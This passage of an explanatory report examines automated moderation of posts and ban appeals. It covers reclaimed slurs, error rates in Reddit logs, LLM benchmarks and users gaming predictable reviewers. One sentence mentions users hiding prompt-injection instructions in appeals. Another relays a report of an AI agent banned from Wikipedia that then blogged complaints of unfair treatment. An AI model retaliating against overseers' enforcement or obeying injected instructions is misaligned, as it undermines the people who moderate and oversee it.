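The annotators and the systems often judged posts under different assumptions. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, but only the longer prompt gave the models that instruction. The basic prompt did not mention the author, so a model that labeled a post derogatory, as if a hostile stranger had written it, may have given a reasonable answer to that prompt. The longer prompt also changed several things at once, so GPT-4o's improvement may have come from the instruction about the author and not from the definitions.

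The annotators also disagreed with one another. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two people. On whether a slur was reclaimed at all, alpha was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the anti-gay slur and −0.03 for the n-word. The six people who labelled the n-word posts agreed no better than chance, so a majority vote of their answers does not produce a reliable label. Even an excellent reader would struggle to match such labels, so the very low kappas for the n-word cannot show that the systems understand Black users worst.

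Another part of the *IYKYK* study gives better evidence of that. Annotators also said whether they would want software to report each post, first if its author belonged to their community and then if the author did not. For the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.42 for an author from the community and 0.14 for an outsider. Perspective gave no post containing the n-word a score below 0.40. In effect, it scored these posts as if outsiders had written them, although the word's acceptability depends heavily on who says it. For "bitch" the two gaps were similar, at 0.18 and 0.22.

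The labels also don't cover the r/pics user's case. Someone who asks what is wrong with a slur is neither reclaiming it nor insulting anyone, but the audit would count "neither" as derogatory. The same applies to the cigarette post, so the audit could mark a system wrong for correctly recognising such posts as harmless.

The posts are also not all typical of what people write online, since 141 of the 300 came from DynaHate, a dataset for which people deliberately wrote messages to fool a classifier. As Chance and Chang acknowledge, WildGuard was built mainly to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Its result is a reason not to use it for a job it wasn't designed for, but provides little evidence about what a tool designed for appeals could do.

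GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and the versions of Llama, Gemma and WildChat in the audit are small. A platform choosing an appeals system in December 2026 could use much stronger models than these.

### Newer models and more context

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. They used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences about seven groups. All four models scored above 0.95 for balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful sentences a model catches and the share of harmless ones it leaves alone.

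HateCheck includes sentences that quote hate to condemn it, and a model that flagged most of them could not have scored so well. Recent models can therefore probably handle many plain mentions, including a question as direct as the r/pics user's. Reclaimed slurs remained a weak point. Models wrongly flagged sentences about some groups more often than others, and Wang and Song traced most of these differences to reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. HateCheck is a fairly easy test, though. Its sentences are short and artificial, and it has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on it.

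Performance on real posts was lower. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in posts in three languages. The best average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and other posts was about 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English. The English winner used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, and a database of reclaimed terms.

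These scores rose and fell with agreement among the annotators, which had an alpha of 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. In the Italian test posts, the variants "forcio", "forci" and "forcia" appeared 61 times and were reclaimed every time, while 451 of the 456 posts containing "trans" were not reclaimed. Software could therefore score well on Italian by learning which words are usually reclaimed, without working out what the writer meant.

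The competition also tested whether knowing more about the author helps. For Italian and Spanish, teams could give their systems the author's profile description as well as the post. Adding the description lowered the score in more than half of the comparisons, and the best improvement was only about 0.03. Some teams blamed profiles that contained little more than "Music lover" or "Madrid".

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained part of their system to estimate whether an author was likely to belong to the LGBTQ+ community. On their development data, the system did no better than an ordinary classifier that read the same posts and profiles. They also warned that profiling users raises privacy, consent and stereotyping problems. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting identity to improve moderation because it supports surveillance. A volunteer moderator who has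 known a member for years doesn't have to guess their identity from a profile, but in a subreddit of 29 million people, the moderator usually won't know the user either.

The rest of the conversation may be more useful than a profile. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which systems' F1 scores rose by two to six points out of 100 when they also read context such as earlier comments or the headline under discussion. In other studies, generic extra context made little difference or worsened the results.

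Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found that moderation tools could perform worse when given more context. The tools agreed with members of the targeted groups on 63.6% of posts overall, but on only 59.6% of posts that came with a surrounding conversation. A language model wrote those conversations, so they may be a poor substitute for real threads. People inside and outside the targeted group disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often called a post toxic. A small model trained on labels from inside the groups beat the existing tools by 5.5 percentage points overall and by 9 points on posts with conversations. Communities could therefore improve the software by supplying their own judgements, at least where their members broadly agree.

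None of these studies gave a leading 2026 model everything an r/pics moderator can look at, including the offending post, the account's history and the user's explanation, so the results don't rule out that such a model would do well. They do show that adding a definition or a profile does not reliably fix the problem, and that a community may not have a single view that software could learn.

### When software is too lenient

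A system can avoid false positives by flagging very little. In the tests by Gligorić and colleagues, Perspective's score for insults wrongly flagged only 4% of the replies that challenged hate, but it missed 61% of the hateful statements. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was acceptable, its scores fell even for derogatory posts, so more real abuse could get through.

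Wang and Song found that even models with high overall accuracy missed abuse. They compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations often described hostility to women as personal dislike. For example, a model might read "women like you" as a remark about one person, but treat the same phrase about trans people as an attack on the group. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex did not close the gap. It also led one model to miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition did not list.

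A slur can be harmful even when the speaker belongs to the group it targets. Chance and Chang point out that people sometimes use these words to demean others in their own community. One trans person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed did not feel entitled to reclaim the anti-gay slur because they felt it belonged more to gay men who are not trans. Software that excused the slur whenever the speaker was LGBTQ+ could leave this interviewee exposed to abuse. Software also cannot easily check who a speaker is, and users could learn to claim whichever identity gets them unbanned.

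Some communities avoid the problem by prohibiting a word outright, as r/pics does with the anti-gay slur. A gay user who reclaims the word still breaks the rule, so whoever reviews the appeal only has to decide whether the user's explanation justifies another chance. Such a rule is simpler to enforce, but it restricts the people it is supposed to protect.

Even the r/pics moderator's example is ambiguous. A puzzled teenager and a troll who enjoys making moderators read the slur again could both ask what is wrong with it in the same words. A follow-up question would often show which of them was asking.

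## How often are automated moderation decisions wrong, and would better models settle the matter?

No one seems to have published an error rate for software that decides ban appeals in volunteer-run communities. Benchmarks, the test sets researchers use to compare models, mostly cover single posts. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply platform rules to images and text, leaves out appeals, penalties against whole accounts and any rule that depends on a user's history. The best evidence from real communities comes from records of what moderators did after software acted on posts and comments.

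### Reddit's public moderation logs

Some subreddits publish a log of their moderators' actions. *The Gray Area* uses five years of these logs from 24 subreddits, up to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers kept only approvals and removals, which left about 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million posts and comments. Bots took 44% of these actions.

The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken opposite actions on the same post or comment. Disputed cases contained 13.5% of all actions. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last. In 93% of those, a person approved something directly after a bot had removed it.

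One of the removed comments began "fellow europoor here" and said the writer would keep some body fat until spring. AutoModerator removed it because the subreddit's filter for racist terms included "europoor", a joking word for a European. Another filter, which enforced a ban on transgender topics, looked for the letters "tren" and caught "entrenched".

### Why 87% is not an error rate

The 87% is a share of disputed cases, so it doesn't measure how often automated removals are wrong. If moderators restored one of a bot's million removals and disputed nothing else, the figure would be 100%.

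The paper's counts imply that people reversed at most roughly 7% of bot actions. Disputed cases involving a bot contained 266,786 actions, and every dispute takes at least two, so there were at most about 133,000 such cases. Bots took nearly 1.9 million actions in total.

The true error rate could be higher, because a moderator has to notice a bad removal before reversing it. In some political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot", including one from a user who described themselves as scrolling through comments "like an idiot". Moderators rarely disputed these removals, so most of them look the same in the log as correct ones. The error rate could also be lower, because moderators reversed some removals for reasons other than a mistake. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If one moderator removed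 a thread and another restored it later, every comment in it would count as disputed.

The 13.5% figure is the share of moderation actions that were part of disputes, though the paper also describes it as one in seven moderation cases. Each dispute involves at least two actions, so at most about 8% of the posts and comments can have been disputed.

These subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. Their bots mostly matched keywords. The logs are good evidence that keyword filters remove harmless comments, but they contain almost nothing about language models.

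### Two figures that are hard to reconcile

*The Gray Area* also reports that only 46% of disputed actions belong to cases involving a bot. This figure can be much lower than the 87% because it is a share of actions rather than sequences, and a long quarrel between two people includes many actions but counts as only one sequence.

Fewer than 8% of disputed sequences began and ended with a person, yet cases involving only people contained 54% of the disputed actions. For the length of disputes to explain this gap, those between people would have needed about 28 actions each, even if every dispute with a bot took just two. Moderators are unlikely to have removed and restored the average disputed comment that often. The paper does not explain the difference. The researchers identified bots by looking for names containing strings such as "auto" or "bot", so they may have counted some scripts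 as people.

The discrepancy matters because better software could prevent many of the bots' mistakes but could not resolve disputes between people as easily. If the sequence figures are right, there were at most about 11,000 disputes between people alone, or 0.3% of the posts and comments in the logs. If those disputes took only two actions each, there were about 156,000, or 4%. It is much clearer that when people overrode bots, they were nearly always restoring something.

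### Language models on the same cases

The researchers also gave 24,000 of these cases to six language models, using the policy-as-prompt method described earlier. Half of the cases were disputed, and half of both the disputed and undisputed cases had ended in removal. The researchers treated the last action in the log as the correct answer.

They scored the answers with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals, so a model cannot get a good score by always giving the more common answer. When the two outcomes are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5.

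Llama 70B, the best model overall, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases handled only by people. It scored 0.59 where a person and a bot had disagreed, and 0.51 where people had disagreed with each other. No model scored above 0.52 on disputes between people, which is little better than chance.

The score of 0.61 on undisputed cases is also poor, and missing information may be part of the reason. Moderators removed one comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!", and nobody could tell why from the comment and a list of rules alone. The reason may have been in the thread or in the user's record.

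The published abstract of *The Gray Area* calls improving the models "unpromising", because disputed cases are inherently harder. The researchers base this on a measure called pointwise V-information (PVI), which shows how much a comment's text helps a model predict the outcome:

PVI = log₂(probability of the actual outcome, given the text) − log₂(probability of that outcome without the text)

Half of the sampled cases ended in removal, so without the text the probability of either outcome is 50%. PVI is 0.68 if the text raises the probability of the actual outcome to 80%, and −2.32 if the text lowers it to 10%. The "way back up" comment had a PVI of −2.41, so the model assigned its removal a probability of about 9%.

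Disputes between people had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions. However, the researchers calculated PVI with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and gave it only the comment. A low value shows only that the text did not help that model. A much stronger model that could also read the thread and the user's history might still succeed, so the evidence does not justify the word "unpromising".

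### Newer benchmarks

In early tests, language models missed most violations. *LLM-Mod* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 cleared 92% of acceptable Reddit posts but caught only 43% of those that broke a rule.

Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *PluRule*, tested newer models on the rules of 1,989 subreddits. They collected 13,371 comments that moderators had replied to, saying they broke a rule, and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that had drawn no such reply. For each comment, they gave a model the rules and the discussion and asked it to pick the broken rule or answer "no rules broken". GPT-5.2 was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for always answering "no rules broken".

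This comparison makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was, because the program would never catch a violation. GPT-5.2 named the correct rule for 43% of the violations and cleared 72% of the other comments. It also lost marks when it found a violation but cited the wrong rule. In r/santamonica, for example, one user told another "You must work for Dell" and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, but the correct answer was a rule against calling people paid shills. This mistake might not change the outcome of an appeal.

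Wrongly accusing a user would be more serious, and GPT-5.2 flagged 28% of the comments that counted as acceptable. Moderators may have overlooked violations in some of these comments, so the real error rate could be lower.

GPT-5.2 was right 69% of the time on civility rules, but only 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments. Most communities mean roughly the same thing by civility, but a comment that counts as low-effort in a history forum may be welcome in a forum for jokes. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) found that subreddits enforce even seemingly shared norms differently, often by unwritten criteria. Adding the discussion, the original post and labels showing who wrote what improved GPT-5.2's accuracy by less than three points. However, GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and stronger models might use the same context better.

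The most encouraging result for language models comes from a study of the social network Bluesky. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts by hand under Bluesky's policy. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation service, which combines software and people.

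Only 27 of those 1,000 posts were harmful. Gemini caught about 18 of them but also flagged about 15 harmless posts. Bluesky's service caught about three and flagged no harmless ones. Gemini's better score therefore came entirely from catching more harmful posts, so a moderator who worries mainly about false positives would have little reason to prefer it on this evidence. With so few harmful posts, though, a handful of different decisions would change the scores considerably. Bluesky's service did make false positives in a separate sample of posts it had labelled as harmful, 16% of which the researchers considered harmless.

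A single accuracy figure can hide this difference between kinds of error. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared models on seven safety benchmarks and found that one flagged 85% of harmless content, while another missed 54% of harmful content. A model's errors can also depend on the standard it applies. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes models that matched ordinary benchmark labels well but made different errors under separate moderation criteria. Under one criterion, most errors were false positives, apparently because the models gave too much weight to surface features of the text.

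In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026), Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. On PluRule, they first gave each model all of a subreddit's rules, then added the five most similar comments its moderators had already decided on.

These precedents raised Jev's accuracy from 53% to 65% in the six communities with the most data. Across the whole PluRule test, where many subreddits had few earlier decisions, its accuracy rose from 48% to 54%. On a test of Facebook's hate-speech policy, it rose from 29% to 52%. Laya gained much less on the Facebook test and almost nothing on PluRule, so the benefit depends on the model.

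Mazzoni and Failla also checked how often Jev was right when it reported a confidence of at least 0.8. On Bluesky posts, it reached that level about 72% of the time, and 94% of those answers were correct. On the PluRule test, it reached that level 41% of the time, and 68% of those answers were correct. Jev could identify generally harmful posts fairly reliably, but almost a third of its confident answers about a community's own rules were wrong.

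### A reviewer that is right 90% of the time

We can't tell much from a reviewer's accuracy unless we know what share of appeals deserve to succeed. Between April and December 2021, r/pics received 6,543 appeals and granted 846 of them, or 12.9%. Suppose that the same share of 1,000 new appeals, 129, deserve to succeed, and that an automated reviewer is right about 90% of those and 90% of the rest. The 90% figure is assumed for illustration.

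| | Granted | Denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves to be granted | 116 | 13 | 129 |
| Does not deserve to be granted | 87 | 784 | 871 |
| Total | 203 | 797 | 1,000 |

Only 13 of the 797 denials (1.6%) are wrong, but those 13 are a tenth of the users who deserved to come back. Moderators who checked 100 denials would expect to find one or two mistakes and might conclude that the system worked well.

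The reviewer also wrongly grants 87 appeals, which is 43% of those it grants. Moderators are more likely to notice these mistakes than wrongful denials, because some of the users will misbehave again, whereas a sincere user whose appeal fails may leave. Moderators can also ban the users who misbehave again.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Software that denied every appeal would be right 87% of the time, almost as often as this reviewer, but it would never reverse a wrongful ban.

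Better models could make a large difference. If the reviewer were right 99% of the time, then of every 1,000 appeals it would wrongly deny about one and wrongly grant about nine. Moderators who still objected could hardly cite the number of mistakes as their reason.

### The case against the moderators

r/pics also provides the strongest evidence that moderators overestimate how much their own judgement adds. Atreja and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same 6,543 appeals. It used logistic regression, an old statistical method, and saw only the single words and pairs of words in the user's first message. When the researchers tested it on appeals that it had not seen in training, it predicted whether moderators had granted them with a macro-F1 of 0.83. Predicting that every appeal would fail would score only 0.47.

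The classifier predicted most of the moderators' decisions without account histories, private notes or follow-up conversations. This may suggest that the moderators' investigations seldom changed the outcome. A current language model could read the history and notes as well as the appeal, and would probably predict the decisions more accurately.

Moderators also make mistakes and disagree with one another. In *The Gray Area*, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than that colleague. The researchers take this as a sign that experienced moderators correct less experienced ones, but it could also mean that senior moderators prevail when they disagree with junior ones. In the AppealMod trial, 175 of the 438 users who went through Reddit's ordinary appeals process received no reply, whereas software could at least have answered them all.

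Professional moderators do not provide a neutral standard either. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) asked 863 registered users of a US publisher's comment sections to judge real comments. The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments in categories such as hate speech and personal attacks, and their decisions matched the publisher's AI system more closely than its professional moderators. The comparison is imperfect because the AI only decided whether to hold a comment for a moderator, while the professionals decided whether to block it. But when software disagrees with moderators, its decisions may sometimes be closer to what the community wants.

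The fair comparison is between software and real moderators, who may be tired or may not reply at all. Imperfect software could still treat users better than they do.

### Predicting a decision and making the right one

The r/pics classifier was probably much worse at recognising successful appeals than its macro-F1 of 0.83 suggests. Atreja and colleagues give only this combined score. If the classifier made both kinds of error equally often, it missed about 250 of the 846 successful appeals and wrongly predicted success for about 250 others. It would be right 92% of the time overall but would turn away 30% of the users whom the moderators let back in, three times the imaginary reviewer's rate, despite its higher overall accuracy.

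A prediction can also match the moderators' decision when that decision was wrong. If moderators rejected an angry appeal from a user banned by mistake, a classifier that predicted the rejection would be scored as correct. It might learn that apologies succeed and complaints fail, and then apply that pattern to users with good reason to complain.

Unanswered appeals create a similar problem. The data records whether moderators granted an appeal, so the failed appeals probably include many that nobody answered. A classifier trained on this data would learn to treat an appeal that moderators ignored in a busy week like one they read and rejected.

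To find out which decisions were right, researchers would need people who had no part in the bans to review them. They would also need to see how users behaved after returning, including some whose appeals the moderators would have denied. Even a high score for agreement with past decisions cannot replace this evidence.

The newer benchmarks have the same weakness. PluRule takes its correct answers from moderators' public replies, some of them many years old, but matches them to the rules each subreddit had in November 2025. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents can carry past inconsistency and bias into new decisions. *Asking for It*, which presents models trained on moderation records from Reddit and the similar network Lemmy, notes that communities change their rules and enforce them inconsistently. Its models identified the relevant rule better than earlier systems did, which shows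 that software can get better at imitating moderators, but a model that imitated them perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

### Mistakes and disagreements about the rules

Better models should remove many of the errors in the moderation logs. A language model that can interpret ordinary English should not confuse "entrenched" with a transgender topic, and it can recognize the "europoor" comment as a joke about the writer. The test in *The Gray Area* supports this, since the models did almost as well on cases where people had corrected bots as on undisputed human decisions. Models may also make fewer mistakes about quotations and reclaimed slurs as they improve.

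Other cases are difficult because people disagree about what the rule means. Majumdar and colleagues studied posts on which two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, reached different decisions under the same Bluesky policy. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.27 on these posts, compared with 0.81 when the team first labelled the whole dataset.

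Gemma classified one post, an obscene insult to Christ and to the reader, as intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen classified it as rude. One researcher accepted both answers, and the other preferred Gemma's. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. In those cases, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. A more capable model might explain either reading more clearly, but it could not find a single correct answer in a policy that supports both. The people labelling the posts were not expert moderators, who might have agreed more often.

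When two moderators of a subreddit that prohibits low-effort posts disagree about a one-word joke, they can talk it over, ask a colleague and settle on an interpretation that guides later decisions. Neumann and colleagues argue that this is part of how a community governs itself, because its members work out what their rules mean by applying them. If a language model takes over that work, moderators handle fewer cases and may lose the experience they need to revise the rules. They may also reword rules to keep the model from misinterpreting them, until the guidelines contain only what the software can apply. They may keep their instructions to the model secret so that users cannot get around them, which would leave the community unable to discuss the rules that actually apply.

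These are predictions, because the paper does not study any community that has made the change. Moderators who write the instructions and read the software's logs might keep much of their experience. Trying to explain a rule to a model might even reveal disagreements they had not noticed.

Software would at least apply the same interpretation to everybody, but moderators would still have to decide the difficult cases. They could vote on each one, add the result to the instructions and let a model decide similar cases from then on. Jev's improvement with precedents suggests that this could work to some extent. The moderators would also need to know which cases were difficult, and Jev's confidence was not a reliable guide to that on community rules.

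In the 1,000-appeal example, a better model could help some of the 13 deserving users by understanding a joke or reading the thread, but it could not settle cases on which two careful moderators would disagree. The table puts each of those users in one row or the other, but nobody can say which row is correct until the team decides what its rule means and how much risk it will accept.

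## How do users adapt to an automated reviewer they can predict?

The r/politicalhumor moderator expected users to learn how to pass an automated review. He told Atreja and colleagues that after a while "other people kind of figure out what's going on", and moderators then get a "planned response". He said the investigation loses some of its value once users can find out the answer in advance.

Suppose an automated reviewer asks every banned user which rule they broke, and lifts the ban if the reply names the right rule and includes an apology. Because the reviewer treats similar replies alike, a user whose appeal failed can compare it with one that succeeded and work out what was missing. Somebody posts the successful wording, and later users copy it. A correct answer is then no longer good evidence that a user has thought about the rule.

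A correct answer can become almost uninformative once it circulates among users. Suppose one appeal in five is sincere, and that 80% of sincere users and 20% of insincere users can explain the rule unaided. A user who explains it correctly then has a 50% chance of being sincere. If the answer circulates, and 95% of sincere users and 90% of insincere users give it, that chance falls to 21%, barely above the 20% that moderators would have assumed without asking.

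A single user would struggle to work out an automated reviewer's rule, because moderators may mute them after one attempt. Members of a large community could learn from far more attempts by sharing their results. r/pics received 6,543 appeals in nine months of 2021, so if one user in a hundred had posted their appeal and its result, newcomers would have had about 65 examples. Examples would accumulate faster if many subreddits used the same software.

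A language model's decisions are harder to predict than a keyword rule's, but language models also give users a new way to prepare. Users can paste a subreddit's posted rules and a draft appeal into a public chatbot, ask whether a moderator should accept the appeal, and revise it until the answer is yes. The subreddit's own reviewer may reach a different decision, but rehearsing takes almost no effort. Some users will also try prompt injection, hiding instructions to the model inside the appeal.

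### When is faking an answer worth the effort?

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of a school that admits children based on the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with children's results. Parents could then fill an attic with unread books to get their child admitted.

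Their model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule. The Contestant sees the rule and can alter their input, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. If x is the original input, y the altered one, f the rule and c the cost, the Contestant picks the y that gives the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

The rule returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so a Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. Contestants who would fail alter their input only if they can pass with changes that cost less than 2. Those who would already pass leave theirs unchanged. The Jury does well when its verdict matches the correct verdict on the original input, which in the school example means the books the family owned before it heard about the rule.

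For appeals, the benefit of returning to the community and the effort an appeal takes are both easier to measure in minutes. Suppose a sincere user would spend up to 20 minutes to return, and an insincere one up to 3. These two values are invented, but users did take about five minutes to complete AppealMod's form.

| | Return is worth | Five-minute form | Same form, filled in by a tool in 30 seconds |
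|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere user | 20 minutes | Completes it | Completes it |
| Insincere user | 3 minutes | Gives up | Completes it |

Without the tool, any form that takes between 3 and 20 minutes to fill out separates the two users, even if nobody reads the answers. Once the tool is available, a completed form is no longer evidence of which user sent it.

Moderators could try to restore the difference with a longer form. If the tool always cuts the time to a tenth, the form would have to take more than 30 minutes by hand to deter an insincere user who has the tool, but a sincere user without it would give up after 20 minutes. The longer form would therefore keep honest people from submitting appeals unless they automated them.

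Raising the requirement has a drawback in the school example too. If a place is worth slightly more than the cost of 50 books and the school wants families that own 100, it can demand 150. Families with 100 will buy 50 more, and families with fewer won't, because the books they need would cost more than the place is worth. The school admits the children it wants, but many of their parents have wasted money on books.

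Hardt and colleagues proved that software can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs are fairly simple in structure, as with books. For costs in general, the problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can be hard. These hardness results concern the worst cases, and a subreddit can manage with a merely decent rule.

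Moderators can learn more from an experiment with spam on Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Hardt and colleagues built a classifier that accounted for how some changes hurt a spammer more than others. A spammer can freely reword a message, but removing its link to malware defeats its purpose. The classifier beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming.

A user banned for misinformation can easily promise to delete the posts, but a moderator can check whether they are gone. Deleting them is a loss to someone who still wants to spread the claims. Years of ordinary participation are also harder to produce on demand than a well-written appeal.

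Moderators can also make users wait before appealing, and writing tools cannot shorten the wait. Some of the Discord servers that Lee and colleagues studied reject appeals sent too soon after the offence, for example within two weeks. One moderator said that people who appeal right away essentially never succeed. But waiting takes no effort, and it is hardest on the users who miss the community most. It filters out insincere users only if they lose interest in the meantime.

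### Evidence from filters

No one seems to have published a study of users gaming an automated reviewer of ban appeals, so the moderator's remark is still a prediction. Much better evidence shows that people adapt to the filters that remove posts. For example, the r/pics user who misspelled a slur to get past a bot changed just a letter or two, with almost no effort.

Whole communities can do the same. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders, after Instagram had restricted some of their hashtags. Users switched to altered spellings, which became more complex over time. The communities around the altered tags were more active and shared more content about self-harm. Users could evidently still find one another through the new spellings, so the restriction did not break up the group.

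Moderators therefore have to keep updating AutoModerator as users' behaviour and language change, according to a summary of research in *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024). They usually do this after the filter has made mistakes. *ModSandbox* (2022) describes moderators who revise their rules in response to past misses and false alarms, and presents a tool that tests a rule on existing posts to find likely errors sooner. Such a test cannot include spellings that nobody has invented yet. Reddit also reassesses its site-wide rules as it encounters "new ways to game the system", Christopher Slowe, a Reddit executive, told TechRadar in *How Reddit turned its millions of users into a content moderation army*.

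Upkeep is also a theme of *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of AutoModerator. The researchers worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. They recommended audit tools to help moderators tune their filters, and a repository where communities could share tools. Sharing would save volunteers a lot of work, but it could also make evasion easier, because a user who learned to get past one subreddit's filter could get past every copy of it.

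Some filters work only while few people know about them. A moderator of r/pics and r/aww told MIT Technology Review about a formatting habit that helped AutoModerator pick out automated spam accounts. A spammer who reads about the habit can drop it without losing anything, but a filter for links to a spammer's shop would still work after the spammer learned about it.

Language models should make altered spellings less useful for disguising abuse, since they can often recognise a misspelled word from its context. This does not help much with planned appeals, which are polite, relevant and well spelled. Such an appeal may be untrue, but nothing in the text would show that.

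### Appeals written by language models

The Discord moderators treated the length of an appeal as a sign of effort, and believed longer appeals usually showed more remorse and more thought about the offence. One said that even a poorly written long appeal might show real regret. The r/pics moderator who asked for 200 words reasoned similarly. A user can now produce 200 remorseful words with a chatbot in a few seconds.

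A few of the Discord moderators had received appeals that they suspected a language model had written. They were not very worried, because they thought they could easily spot such appeals. The users had not edited the text to fit their own case, so the moderators took it as further evidence of low effort and rejected the appeals.

Moderators may be too confident that they can spot AI-written appeals, because they don't find out about the ones they miss. Suppose 40 of 100 appeals are AI-written, and 25 of those are unedited. Moderators who recognise only the unedited ones will feel that they are always right, although they have missed 15 of the 40. Users who add details to their AI-written appeals are the most likely to go undetected.

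In experiments reported in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) found that 4,600 people could not tell which self-descriptions a language model had written. The texts were of the kind found on professional, dating and holiday-rental sites. Participants wrongly took features such as contractions and the word "I" as signs of a human writer. An appeal is also a short, personal text meant to make a good impression, so these results are a reasonable guide to how well untrained readers would spot AI-written appeals.

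Practice seems to make people much better at recognizing AI-generated text. In Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), five people who often used language models for writing labeled 300 articles as human-written or AI-generated, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Moderators who read appeals every week may develop a similar skill. But appeals are much shorter than articles, most are not read by five experts, and models have changed since the experiment.

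Reddit moderators who dealt with AI-generated posts sounded less confident than the Discord moderators. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) takes its title from that doubt. The difference may be partly because the Discord moderators were judging a narrower kind of text and had a log of the offence beside it.

The most recent evidence from volunteers comes from Wikipedia and concerns articles, not appeals. In March 2026, its English-language editors prohibited text generated by language models in new and existing articles. According to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and support was overwhelming. Enforcement relies on software as well as editors. Since September, the site has warned users who paste in text that still carries a chatbot's metadata. Such warnings catch careless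 copying, which also gave the Discord appeals away.

An automated reviewer that had only the text would do no better. It might recognise chatbot phrases, but it would also risk rejecting honest people who write formally or had help with their English. Adair reports that Wikipedia lets editors use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content. Moderators could adopt the same rule for appeals. A user with weak English could then describe what happened and have a model correct the grammar, but could not ask it to invent remorse. Nobody could enforce this rule from the finished text alone, though a moderator could ask the user how they wrote it.

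Soon, an appeal may not need to involve any people. In 2026, Gizmodo relayed a report that Wikipedia had banned an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself), which then published blog posts complaining of unfair treatment. An agent that can run a blog can also fill in an appeal form, answer a follow-up question and try again when a mute expires. In the worked example, appealing would then take the user almost no effort, so even someone who hardly cared about returning would appeal.

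### Should the reviewer's rules be secret?

If users game the rules they know, moderators have a reason to keep those rules secret. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that companies hesitate to be open about moderation because they are "afraid of the bad actors who game their systems". Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its results. They acknowledge that some rules may work well only if they stay secret.

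Secrecy also harms users who mean well. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Of these users, 37% did not understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. People who read guidelines may already be more cooperative, so we can't conclude from the survey that openness caused the better attitudes.

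Most communities at the time did not tell users about removals. Users who heard nothing made up their own theories of how moderation worked, which added to their resentment. Appeals can be just as opaque. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* complained that TikTok cites a guideline violation and offers an appeal button, but that users do not know what happens after they click it.

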